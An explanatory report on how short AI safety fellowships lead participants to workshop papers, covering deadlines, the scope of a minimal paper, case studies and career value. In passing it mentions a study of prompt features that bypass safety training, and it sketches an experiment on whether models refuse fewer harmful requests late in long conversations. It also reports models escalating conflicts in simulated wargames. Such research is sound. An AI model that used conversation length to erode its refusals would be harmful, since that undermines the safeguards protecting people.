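# Workshop papers as the goal of short AI safety research projects

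## How short AI safety programmes come to end in a workshop paper

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many people enter the field through a short programme. Some start with a sprint, a weekend research hackathon that ends in a short written report. Others join a fellowship, where an experienced researcher guides a project over two to four months. Many participants aim to finish their project with a workshop paper, a short paper for a one-day event held alongside one of the three main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR).

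Four organisations fairly represent the range of programmes. Apart Research runs weekend sprints and a remote fellowship for people who do well in them. MATS funds fellows to work with established researchers, mostly in Berkeley and London, and ERA runs a similar programme in Cambridge. SPAR pairs part-time fellows with mentors online.

### Workshops and the main track

A conference's main track is its formal publication channel. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook sets a limit of nine pages for the main text. Reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it, authors reply to the reviews in writing, and a senior reviewer called an area chair then weighs the discussion. ICML allows eight pages and ICLR nine, and both also hide authors' names from reviewers. Accepted papers enter the proceedings, the conference's permanent published record. NeurIPS closed main-track submissions on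 6 May 2026 and sent out decisions on 24 September, twenty weeks later.

Failure can also be public, because ICLR keeps every submission online with its authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn ones. It also warns first-time submitters that a typical paper takes "significantly more work than goes into a course project". This is a deterrent for someone with ten weeks and no earlier paper.

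Workshops are smaller than the main conference. A group of researchers proposes a topic, and if the conference accepts the proposal, the group organises a one-day event with its own call for papers, reviewers and deadline. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals. Their themes tend to be narrow. ICML tells prospective organisers that "AI Safety" is too broad a topic to set a proposal apart, so safety papers are spread across more specific workshops. The NeurIPS 2026 workshops include ones on the scientific foundations of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), language model security, and whether one model can reliably grade another.

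In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues describe workshops as a place to discuss "work in progress and future directions". They ask organisers to recruit enough reviewers for every paper to get three reviews and for nobody to review more than three papers. This is a planning target, and it is little guide to how carefully each reviewer reads. They also bar organisers from submitting to their own workshop, along with anyone who has a personal conflict of interest with an organiser, such as the organiser's PhD student. The same rule would presumably apply to a fellow whose mentor organises a workshop.

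Each workshop sets its own paper length. At NeurIPS 2026, AI-Native Academia, a workshop on how scientific institutions should adapt to AI, took short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to nine. The AI for Peace Workshop at ICLR gives three to five pages as the usual range for short papers. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, encourages every workshop to open a track for short or "tiny" papers, partly to reach authors outside the usual conference circuit.

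Archival status is probably the rule that matters most to a newcomer. Every NeurIPS workshop paper is non-archival, which means it stays out of the proceedings and does not count as a formal publication. Authors can therefore extend the work and submit it again elsewhere. Organisers decide whether to post accepted papers online. NeurIPS lets authors submit work from non-archival workshops to its main track, or submit to both at the same time. ICML likewise exempts workshops without published proceedings from its ban on submitting the same work twice. However, Zamzmi and colleagues tell workshop organisers to keep out work already published at a machine learning conference, so the workshop has to come first. Outside NeurIPS, authors need to check each workshop's archival status before they submit.

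### Deadlines and programme dates

Workshop deadlines fall three to four months after main-track deadlines. The dates below are from the 2026 calls for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and the 2027 call for ICLR.

| Conference | Main-track deadline | Suggested workshop deadline | Gap | Workshop decisions due | Workshops held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 30 January 2026 | 18 weeks | 1 March | 26–27 April |
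| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 12 weeks | 15 May | 10–11 July |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 16 weeks | 29 September | 11–13 December |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 18 weeks | 26 February | 29–30 April |

Workshops notify authors within about a month, compared with nearly five months for the NeurIPS main track. Workshops do not always follow the host conference's dates. According to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the workshop took submissions until 8 May, two weeks after ICML's suggested date, and planned to notify authors on 12 June, four weeks after ICML's cut-off for doing so.

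Set beside the programmes, the calendar looks like this:

| Programme | Dates | Workshop round | Where the suggested deadline falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 16 February – 16 May | ICML 2026 | tenth week of thirteen |
| MATS, summer 2026 | June – August, 12 weeks | NeurIPS 2026 | around the end |
| ERA, summer 2026 | 6 July – 11 September | NeurIPS 2026 | eighth week of ten |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 28 September – 4 December | ICLR 2027 | eight weeks after the end |

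SPAR fellows had the least time to produce a paper. SPAR projects take 5 to 20 hours a week, so a fellow had worked roughly 50 to 200 hours by 24 April. Anyone who missed the ICML round could wait for NeurIPS, but its workshop date came fifteen weeks after the programme closed, and the mentor's formal commitment had presumably ended by then.

The two summer programmes fit the NeurIPS round well. This is weak evidence that they were planned around it, since university holidays explain a summer programme just as easily, and ERA has run its fellowship every summer since 2021. The first autumn cohort at MATS doesn't fit any round closely. The next MATS cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, so the ICLR date falls in its second week, far too early for a project that starts with the programme.

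Conferences also settle their workshops late. NeurIPS told organisers on 11 July 2026 whether their proposals had succeeded, seven weeks before the suggested paper deadline. The interval was five weeks for ICML and almost nine for ICLR. An ERA fellow who started on 6 July chose a topic before anyone could know which workshops would exist. Recurring workshops offer some guidance, but NeurIPS and ICLR give a returning series no advantage, and ICML says it tends to prefer first or second editions. A summer project can therefore plan for the NeurIPS round but has to pick the workshop halfway through.

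### From a weekend to a paper at Apart Research

Apart has the most explicit route from no experience to a paper. Teams begin with a 48-hour sprint and submit a report. Apart picks promising teams based on their reports, giving little weight to credentials, and offers them a place in the Studio, a remote stage of four to six weeks.

According to Apart Research's *Welcome to the Apart Lab Studio!*, a team in the Studio first spends about two weeks turning its sprint report into something polished enough to share, such as a blog post. It can then choose to spend about four weeks on a formal research proposal, possibly as part of a funding application. Participants direct their own work, book feedback sessions with staff when they want them, and fill in a short progress form each week. Apart invites the teams with the most suitable proposals into its fellowship, where they work towards a conference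 paper for four to six months. It sometimes invites a reliable participant whose own proposal was not selected to join another team.

Most participants leave Apart Research's programmes along the way, as Apart intends. In a funding appeal with figures from November 2025, it described a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit". By that month, more than 5,000 people had taken part in 45 sprints and submitted 485 reports. The Studio had supported 45 sprint participants since it opened in December 2024. The fellowship had taken 105 fellows since 2023 and produced 22 peer-reviewed publications.

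Dividing 22 papers by 485 sprint reports gives 4.5%, which is at best a rough yield, not the chance that a given report becomes a paper. Apart Research does not trace each publication back to a particular report, so some of the 22 may have started inside the fellowship. Many of the 485 reports came from teams that never wanted to continue, and teams with recent reports have had little time to develop them. This lag is visible in an earlier funding request, where Apart reported that for 2023, ten of 24 fellows had finished, three papers had been accepted at workshops or conferences, and five more were still under review. Apart separately lists work that people publish after leaving as alumni papers. The total of 22 also does not distinguish four-page workshop papers from full main-track papers. In an undated job notice, Apart gives a count of more than 30 peer-reviewed papers, and the difference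 could reflect a later date or a broader definition.

Apart also says that in recent rounds "many" Studio proposals became NeurIPS workshop papers directly, with no fellowship in between. If so, six weeks of part-guided work after a weekend can be enough to produce a workshop paper. But the number must be small. NeurIPS holds its workshops in December and takes papers months earlier, so the Studio, which opened in December 2024, had been through only one NeurIPS round by November 2025. For that round the same appeal lists four workshop papers from Apart teams, one of them a spotlight at the interpretability workshop, plus one acceptance for a sprint follow-up whose team had since moved into the fellowship. Alumni had at least two more. So the claim is based on about five papers, perhaps seven, and some of those may have come from fellows. Apart's own teams had one main-track acceptance in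 the same period.

The programmes' costs are modest. Apart puts them at about $1,000 for each Studio participant, $5,000 for each fellow, and $12,500 for a sprint with 300 or more people, or around $40 a head. The fellowship has had nearly five fellows for every publication, so each paper has cost roughly $24,000. That estimate applies recent average costs to every cohort since 2023 and leaves out the free computing time that partners supply. Apart's figures come from an appeal to donors, in which it also argues that each extra participant costs less than the average.

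The format may be changing. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a profile of Apart's chief executive, describes a full-time, in-person fellowship of six to eight weeks in 2026, meant to produce "publishable research". Fellows would have less than half the calendar time of the remote version, but possibly as many working hours.

### MATS and the months after the programme

MATS is better funded. For its twelve-week main programme in summer 2026, it offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. The research manager helps with planning and progress, while the mentor guides the research. About three quarters of fellows continue into an extension phase, which MATS now funds for six to twelve months.

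Most of the publishing seems to happen in that second period. The best evidence is a retrospective by MATS on the extension that ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, after a ten-week main programme. Fifty fellows applied and 36 got in. Applicants needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, generally from a grant-maker. Almost all of them wanted more time because they had only just built momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from publishable results. A MATS paper from that year therefore took more like six or seven months than ten weeks, counted from the start of the main programme. The figures leave out fellows who stopped at the end of the main programme.

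The MATS retrospective is inconsistent about how many of the 36 fellows had a paper accepted. In the summary at the top, MATS states that 75% published results in some form, which could be a paper, a forum post or code, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference". Read literally, this means that 27 fellows published something and about 15 of them, or 43% of the cohort, had a paper accepted. Further down, MATS applies the 57% to "the total cohort", which would mean that about 20 or 21 fellows, or three quarters of those who published anything, had a peer-reviewed paper.

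The sample adds to the uncertainty, because only 18 of the 36 fellows answered the follow-up survey and 16 answered the one at the end of the programme. MATS's career figures match whole numbers of people out of 18 (17% without work is three respondents, for instance), but 75% and 57% do not. The closest match is 14 of 18 who published and eight of those 14 accepted, which would favour the lower reading. This is weak evidence, since MATS also drew on conversations with staff, who may have known about papers by fellows who never replied. If the higher figure describes only the respondents, about ten of them had a peer-reviewed paper. The true share for all 36 could then be anywhere from 28%, if none of the others had one, to 78%, if all of them did. People with good news are probably more likely to answer, so the lower half of that range deserves more weight.

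MATS describes papers as "conference" and "peer-reviewed" without saying how many were workshop papers. The deadlines for the NeurIPS main track (22 May) and the ICML interpretability workshop (29 May) both fell during the extension.

In its call for summer 2026, MATS gave its latest totals as 446 fellows over four years, who had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. That is about one paper for every three fellows and an average of nearly 50 citations per paper. MATS also reports an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 papers have at least 37 citations each. A good part of the output has therefore found readers, but the totals still don't separate workshop papers from other work, and "co-authored" covers anything from leading a project to helping on one.

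### Which programmes set out to publish

The fact that fellows publish at workshops does not show that their programme told them to, let alone that it planned their work around a deadline. Apart Research comes closest to stating a policy. Its 2026 job notice, *Research Project Manager*, describes its Studio and fellowship as "targeting peer-reviewed publication" and asks the manager to check that teams produce what they have promised. That description does not mention a fixed conference date, and in the November 2025 appeal Apart promised participants that they could work "at their own pace".

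In its 2024 retrospective, MATS resolved to keep urging fellows to aim for publications. Its research managers met fellows weekly and focused on papers for conference submission. Conference deadlines shaped many fellows' plans, but MATS was then only considering whether to set soft milestones around them.

SPAR promises that mentors and fellows will "produce concrete work that serves as a strong signal for future opportunities". That could be a workshop paper, a dataset or a policy memo. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, in fields from interpretability to biosecurity, so a single publication target would be hard to impose, and each mentor probably chooses what to aim for.

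The evidence is weaker still for ERA. One of the seven research managers for its AI fellowship, a former fellow of both ERA and MATS, has had work accepted at an ICML workshop on technical AI governance, but it is unclear which of the two programmes the work came from. Some of the outputs ERA highlights, such as a 2024 study of which prompt features bypass a language model's safety training, would suit a machine learning workshop. Others, such as a proposal for a United Nations role in governing AI models, belong to policy debates that have no obvious connection to NeurIPS deadlines.

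## The smallest result that makes a workshop paper

A minimum viable paper is the smallest complete piece of research that reviewers at a chosen workshop would accept. The name comes from the start-up term "minimum viable product", and no AI safety programme appears to use it officially. LASR Labs, a full-time programme in London, perhaps comes closest to the idea. It expects each team of three or four fellows to produce an academic paper, which can be a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper.

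A minimum viable paper makes one claim, gives evidence for it, compares the result with the closest earlier work, and states its limits. For example, a fellow might claim that a language model refuses fewer harmful requests when they come late in a long, otherwise harmless conversation. The evidence would be the model's refusal rates for the same requests at the start and end of a conversation. The fellow would then explain what the closest published experiment measured and what this one adds, and acknowledge that other models may behave differently.

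Reviewers seem very unlikely to accept a paper without the first three parts. It is less clear whether they require the fourth. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, says it is very important to acknowledge key limitations, but he is unsure whether doing so makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

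### Neighbouring kinds of writing

A sprint report may already contain a claim and some evidence, but the team runs the experiment and writes it up in the same weekend, so the sample is usually small and the search for earlier work hurried. A blog post can contain all four parts and needs no review before publication. A preprint is a paper of any length posted online without waiting for peer review, so the same four pages can be a preprint in August and a workshop paper in October.

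A main-track paper usually has to do more with its result than a workshop paper does. Neel Guha (2026), in a guide for students, sorts machine learning papers into eight templates, each with its own arguments that reviewers expect. In a "discovery paper", for example, the authors answer an open question, explain why nobody had answered it before, and show that the answer is useful, such as by suggesting a better way to build some kind of system. Guha doesn't separate workshops from the main track, but the guide's examples are influential full-length papers. A minimum viable paper can probably answer the question and leave out the other two parts.

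The "least publishable unit" is the smallest slice of a result that a journal or conference will accept. People use the term to criticize authors who split one result into several papers to lengthen their publication lists. A minimum viable paper is small because the project was small, and its author has no other finished results from it to publish elsewhere. Extending a workshop paper into a main-track paper isn't splitting either, since the longer version contains the shorter one.

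### ICLR's Tiny Papers

ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which ran in 2023 and 2024, allowed two pages of main text. *Call for Tiny Papers, a DEI initiative* (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion) said a paper could present a simple new idea with an experiment, a modest theoretical result, a follow-up to a published paper, or a new perspective on one. ICLR told reviewers to check that each paper was clear, correct and reproducible, but not to require it to be significant or novel. It also advised against moving most of a full-length paper into appendices to fit the format. The first or last author had to come from an under-represented group, which included anyone who had never submitted to a similar conference.

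ICLR announced its Tiny Papers track only five weeks before the deadline, but it still drew 219 submissions, according to ICLR's *Tiny Papers Strike Back* (2023). ICLR accepted 194 (89%) for its archive, including 34 after revision, and invited 86 to present. Two pages were clearly enough when reviewers judged only whether the work was sound. The 89% acceptance rate is no guide to a newcomer's chances at an ordinary workshop, where the organisers may also want novelty. Unlike non-archival workshop papers, tiny papers counted as formal publications, so authors who wanted to publish a longer version elsewhere would probably have needed new material.

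ICLR repeated the track in 2024 with the same page limit and criteria, then closed it. According to ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025*, the track's aim of bringing in newcomers overlapped with that of the workshops, so each workshop would now run its own track for tiny or short papers. The guidance by Araujo and colleagues had only encouraged support for tiny papers, but ICLR (2026) made it a hard requirement for 2026 workshop proposals.

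The format has therefore survived, but workshops differ on its length and standard. The 2026 call for papers from ICBINB ("I Can't Believe It's Not Better") kept the two-page limit for tiny papers and allowed four pages for short ones. The Latent Implicit Thinking workshop's *Call for papers* combined tiny and short papers into one category of three to five pages. Araujo and colleagues also barred AI-generated papers from these tracks. Authors may get help from AI, but people must do most of the writing and supply the original thought and analysis. A fellow who has an AI agent write up a small experiment would need a workshop that accepts AI authorship in its regular track.

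### Advice on scope

Nanda builds a paper on one to three specific claims, ideally with one to three key experiments for each. A single important claim can be enough if the evidence is strong. How much evidence is needed depends on the kind of claim. One trustworthy example is enough to show that something can happen, but showing that it happens generally takes results from a wide range of settings. Claiming that a new method is worth using requires comparing it with the best alternatives, with real effort put into making them work well. In a project of a few weeks, the easiest claims to support are that something can happen, or that something is true in a narrow situation.

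Nanda's advice draws mostly on interpretability, and he wrote it more for people seeking the truth than for people trying to get into conferences. It describes a good paper, and some workshops may accept weaker ones.

When sprint teams turn their report into a blog post to apply for Apart Research's Studio, Apart suggests that they find the most similar earlier work and explain how theirs differs, add more samples, analyse the uncertainty in their results, and state the limitations. It warns that teams who also try to improve their method are "likely to out-scope" themselves, meaning that they take on more than they can finish. This is presumably because a team can run extra samples through code that already works, whereas a new method can make the earlier results useless for comparison. Nanda also recommends going back to the main experiment near the end of a project, with more models or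 larger samples, if time allows.

Novelty is harder to plan for. Nanda values careful replications and negative results because they change what people should believe, but he thinks many reviewers disagree. The smallest acceptable result therefore depends on the workshop. ICBINB invites papers that analyse why promising ideas fell short, and gives an award for the most surprising negative result. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS took short papers of up to four pages and long ones of up to nine, and welcomed any with a convincing argument that it advanced the field.

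### A summer project in numbers

Many NeurIPS workshops adopted the suggested deadline of Saturday 29 August 2026. A fellow who started at ERA on Monday 6 July and aimed for that deadline had eight working weeks, or 40 working days. The split below is illustrative and not ERA's own plan.

| Dates | Work | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 6–17 July | Choose a question, read the closest earlier work, pick likely workshops | 10 |
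| 20 July – 7 August | Run and check the main experiment | 15 |
| 10–21 August | Write the paper and make the figures | 10 |
| 24–28 August | Get the mentor's comments, revise and submit | 5 |

Nanda recommends switching from research to writing a month before the deadline where possible. Here that would be 29 July, leaving seven working days for the experiment. The table instead allows three weeks for writing and comments, which still leaves the experiment less than half of the time.

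The fellow would have fewer than 40 full days, because talks and workshops also take up time. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for its winter 2027 programme, mentions more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops over eight weeks in 2025, or nearly six events a week. Mentors give feedback in a weekly one-hour call, so a fellow who finishes a draft on 21 August can expect one call about it before the deadline. ERA asks for a symposium presentation and a written output in whatever format suits the project, which doesn't have to be a paper. It leaves advice on where and when to publish to the mentor.

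Three weeks would be enough for the experiment on refusals described earlier. The fellow could take 200 harmful requests, put each one at the start and at the end of a long conversation, and try both versions on three models, which gives 1,200 responses. In the first week, the fellow would write the code and test it on perhaps 20 requests. In the second, they would run the full experiment, grade the responses, and check a sample by hand. In the third, they would repeat the main comparison with freshly written code, as Nanda recommends for critical experiments, and work out the uncertainty.

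The number of requests determines how small an effect the fellow can detect. If a model refuses about half of the requests, the standard error of the difference between the two positions is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or five percentage points. A drop of about 10 points would then pass the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if position had no effect. Nanda advises scepticism about exploratory results unless p is below 0.001, which would take a drop of about 16 points. With only 50 requests, a more likely number for a weekend, the standard error doubles and the two figures become 20 and 33 points. (The calculation treats the two sets of responses as independent. Because the same requests appear in both, a paired analysis would usually detect smaller drops.)

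The timetable leaves no time to train a model to resist the effect or to find out what causes it inside the model. Either would add a second claim that needs its own evidence. If the refusal rate hardly changes, the fellow learns this around the end of July, which is too late to start on a new question. They then have to write up a negative result or miss the deadline.

### From sprint report to workshop paper

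EscalAItion, a project from Apart's multi-agent safety sprint, became a workshop paper unusually quickly after the weekend sprint ended on 1 October 2023. By then, the team had placed language models in simulated military situations and found that the models tended to escalate conflicts, especially after a random event such as a foreign drone entering a country's airspace. The results were preliminary, and the team presented them partly in a chart that marked the more extreme actions in red.

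By mid-December, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues had a paper, *Assessing Risks of Using Autonomous Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Planning*, at the NeurIPS 2023 workshop on multi-agent security. They used established frameworks from international relations to judge how far each decision risked escalation, and compared their quantitative and qualitative results with earlier studies that had been purely qualitative. The main claim was still close to that of the sprint report, and most of the new work went into measuring escalation and relating the result to earlier research.

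The workshop took place less than eleven weeks after the sprint, and the authors must have submitted the paper some time before that. Around then, Apart described its fellowship as lasting three to six months. So a team with a clear result and a well-matched workshop could move much faster than the programme's normal pace.

The project then grew into a full paper. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, eight months after the sprint. The team, which had grown from four authors on the workshop version to six, designed a new wargame and a scoring framework for escalation, and tested five language models.

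EscalAItion was one of the more successful projects of its sprint. Apart Research reported in a funding request that the sprint, on failures in multi-agent systems, drew over 150 sign-ups and 21 projects and led to two NeurIPS workshop papers. Apart links to the papers without naming them, but EscalAItion is almost certainly one. Two more contributions from the sprint went into a review of multi-agent risks by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Apart's partner on the event. Apart does not explain what the other paper's team added after the weekend, but in general it offered its fellows research guidance, project management, internal peer review and deadlines. One undergraduate said this support helped "bridge the gap between a rough hackathon submission" and a conference paper, though Apart chose that testimonial for an appeal to funders.

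Two papers from 21 projects is 9.5%, about twice the rough yield across all of Apart's sprints. With so few projects, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. Apart also picked this sprint as an example of success, and its teams were unusually lucky that a NeurIPS workshop that autumn covered almost the same subject.

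## Whether a workshop paper helps its author's career

Legibility is how easily someone who does not know the author can judge what they did and how well. A four-page paper is more legible than a folder of code or three months of conversations with a mentor. Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that improve a person's later opportunities. Working on a paper can add to all four, but the case for sending it to a workshop rests mostly on the credential. The argument runs:

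1. Employers and academics need evidence about people they don't know.
2. Acceptance at a workshop gives them some.
3. Authors therefore get better positions than they would have got without the paper.

### Evidence about strangers

AI safety organisations have few senior researchers who can supervise beginners, so a bad hire does them a lot of harm. This was a main theme of MATS's interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees put most weight on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on hearing from a trusted colleague who had. MATS concluded that they learn far more this way than from credentials, interviews "or even publications".

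The employer has to know the colleague's standards. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. They suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed, communication and independence. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. None of the recommendations MATS reported was for fellows to publish more.

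MATS calls these findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also chose the organisations and benefits from the conclusion, since a mentored fellowship is a good way to earn that kind of reference.

Still, its admissions figures suggest the same thing. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 49 of the 250 summer 2026 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation (19.6%) made at least one mentor's ranked list, compared with 7.2% of all other applicants. Part of the gap must come from differences between the applicants, because those with such a referee have usually worked in the field already.

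It is less clear that these references identify better researchers. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the previous cohort. Mentors rated fellows with a referee from a safety organisation 7.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the rest. In the 59 cases where MATS could also use its own reviewers' scores, knowing about the referee did not improve predictions of the mentors' ratings. The comparison excludes applicants MATS rejected, so it may understate how informative a reference is.

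People already in the field are often chosen without vetting because someone knows them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair says that when choosing people for his new team, he found it much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a "random person from the internet". A paper makes vetting a stranger quicker, though probably not as quick as messaging a friend. It should therefore matter most to people who live far from Berkeley and London and have no well-known mentor, such as many of Apart Research's sprint participants.

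Academics are a different audience, and many of them have never met anyone in the AI safety community. Transformer cites a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Krueger had urged safety researchers outside universities to write up their work for machine learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. He thought they were giving up the chance to reach experts they had never heard of, and suggested that funders make grants conditional on legible work.

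Some forum users objected that waiting for peer review slows the exchange of ideas, whereas a blog post can draw expert comments the same day. Others said that formatting papers and dealing with reviewers takes time away from research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

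The complaint that publishing is slow applies less to workshops, because an author can post a preprint at once, collect comments on it, and hear from the workshop about a month after the deadline. The objection that publishing takes time away from research is harder to answer, but it comes mostly from people who already have a reputation. One forum writer argued that his blog had reached more neuroscientists than journal articles would have. Another pointed out that the first writer already had a PhD and was unusually active in contacting people, and that a newcomer with neither advantage would struggle to be taken seriously.

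### What an acceptance shows

Listing a workshop paper on a CV as "accepted at NeurIPS" can mislead. Each NeurIPS workshop runs its own call for papers, so a workshop paper has not passed the conference's central review. A hurried recruiter may miss the difference, and one who notices it later may trust the rest of the CV less. Authors can avoid the problem by naming the workshop.

The term "workshop paper" covers several kinds of work. According to Jagielski's note on norms in machine learning and computer security, *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, it is usually preliminary work on its way to a conference. Some projects stop at the workshop because the authors lose interest or somebody else publishes first. Other workshop papers are short versions of papers that a conference has already accepted, which the authors bring to a workshop to reach a particular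 community. Those authors should cite the conference version, since citing the workshop version undersells the work.

Workshops also tend to accept a larger share of submissions than main conferences do. At ICLR 2025, the ICBINB workshop accepted 70% of its submissions and the main conference accepted 32%, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The following example uses those two rates, but its other numbers are made up. Suppose half of the people submitting to each venue are strong researchers. If the workshop accepts 85% of the strong researchers and 55% of the others, it accepts 70% overall, and an acceptance should raise an employer's estimate of the chance that the author is strong from 50% to 61%. If the main conference accepts 50% and 14%, it accepts 32% overall, and the estimate should rise to 78%. An employer can't learn very much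 from an acceptance at a venue that accepts most papers, and may learn more from reading the four-page paper.

AI systems can now write papers that pass workshop review. Lu and colleagues built a system that proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three of its papers to the ICBINB workshop at ICLR 2025. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not agreed beforehand to withdraw it. The other two fell short. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, and warned that such systems could inflate people's research credentials.

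By mid-2026, writing a workshop paper with AI no longer took a specially built system. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) describes giving a coding agent a few papers to start from and a generic outline of the research process. After a few hours on a machine with graphics processors, the agent produced a plausible submission. He concludes that agents can "readily churn out workshop-quality papers" with very little human help, though this is his own judgement of their quality and he doesn't mention sending any to a workshop. Raffel thinks acceptance used to be a noisy but somewhat meaningful sign of a paper's future impact, and worries that the signal may disappear. He thinks a paper's impact might become clearer after about a year, but that is too late for a fellow who needs a job when the programme ends.

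The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organisers analysed all the submissions and reviews from its three editions. Their analysis is the best evidence on how one workshop is coping.

| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Papers with a single author | 9% | – | 24% |
| Papers whose first author led more than one submission | 6% | – | 19% |

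One person was first author of six papers in 2026. Some of the growth would be expected of any new workshop in a popular field. The NeurIPS main track has also grown quickly, from 15,671 submissions in 2024 to 21,575 in 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and around 40,000 in 2026 by Raffel's figure. It grew to about two and a half times its size in two years, compared with more than five times for the workshop.

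The organisers used a detector called Pangram to estimate how much of the writing came from AI. They split each paper into chunks, scored each chunk, and counted those that scored above 0.75 as AI-written. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop chose as its best, had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged. The share of flagged text rose steadily from the spotlight papers to the rejected ones. Heavily flagged papers were much less likely to be accepted, and they were more common among sole authors and people who led several submissions.

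The organisers also desk-rejected 59 of the 801 papers, before any reviewer saw them. They ran automated checks for AI-written abstracts and invented references, then read every paper that either check had flagged. They rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or egregiously fabricated citations. The AI-writing detector helped to choose these papers, so their high scores on it are to be expected. The pattern among the papers that went to reviewers is better evidence.

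Pangram detects a style of writing, which doesn't show who did the research. A fellow who did careful experiments and asked a model to improve their English may get a high score, while someone who let an agent run the whole project and then rewrote the text by hand may get a low one. So the results don't establish that AI-assisted research is worse. Reviewers may also have marked some papers down because the writing sounded like AI.

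The detector also rated almost all reviews as human-written in 2024. In 2026, it flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews and the entire text of 17%, though these scores are rough because reviews are short. Heavily AI-written papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. On the 24 of these papers that had at least one review of each kind, the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points more generous. Since this compares reviews of the same papers, the gap can't be due to AI reviewers getting better papers. However, people who use a model to write their reviews might have been lenient anyway, and 24 papers is a small sample.

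An acceptance therefore still counts for something for a newcomer, but the tier now matters more. The 2026 workshop had room for about 200 posters at the venue and offered virtual posters to other papers that met its standard. An accepted paper could be a spotlight, a poster at the venue or a virtual poster, and a spotlight is much stronger evidence than a virtual poster. A paper written alone probably invites more suspicion than it did in 2024, but its author should be able to dispel that suspicion by explaining in an interview why they chose each experiment.

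Past publications seem to help predict what a person will do next. In a review of its own admissions, MATS (2026) called applicants' publication records its most consistent signal, though it had scores for them from only two of the cohorts it studied. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that the publication record was the strongest predictor in both cohorts of whether a fellow went on to publish. The samples were small (21 and 87 fellows), and only 13 people in the larger one had published by then.

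Mentors' ratings of fellows were harder to predict. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that everything in the application combined explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. (MATS summarizes this as less than 25%, which is true of only one cohort.) No single feature strongly predicted ratings in all three. An earlier paper is therefore reasonable evidence that someone will write another, but weaker evidence that they will be good to work with.

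### Where the authors ended up

In its November 2025 appeal to donors, Apart Research said that publications at top venues provide "the professional validation that enables career transitions". It counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, equal to about 0.6% of its sprint participants or 29% of its fellows. Neither percentage is a success rate, and some of the people placed may never have been fellows. Apart also said it had kept limited records on people who joined sprints at local sites, so it may have missed some placements.

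Not all of Apart's own success stories depend on a paper. Sami Jawhar joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, largely because of a sprint project. Philip Quirke's story better supports the case for papers. He went from an IT job with no AI experience to leading safety research, with five papers and $90,000 in grants along the way. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that Apart's fellowship had saved him one and a half to two years. Apart chose these cases to persuade donors, so they can't show how often a paper helped someone's career.

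MATS has surveyed its alumni more systematically. In 2024, 72 people from its first four programmes responded, or 46% of those eligible. MATS found that 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. When asked how MATS had helped them in hiring, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned legible career capital. One wrote that their new skills and a workshop paper had "led directly" to a job in AI alignment. This is the clearest testimony in any of the surveys that a workshop paper helped its author's career, though the respondent also credited their skills. The most common kind of publication among all respondents was a LessWrong post.

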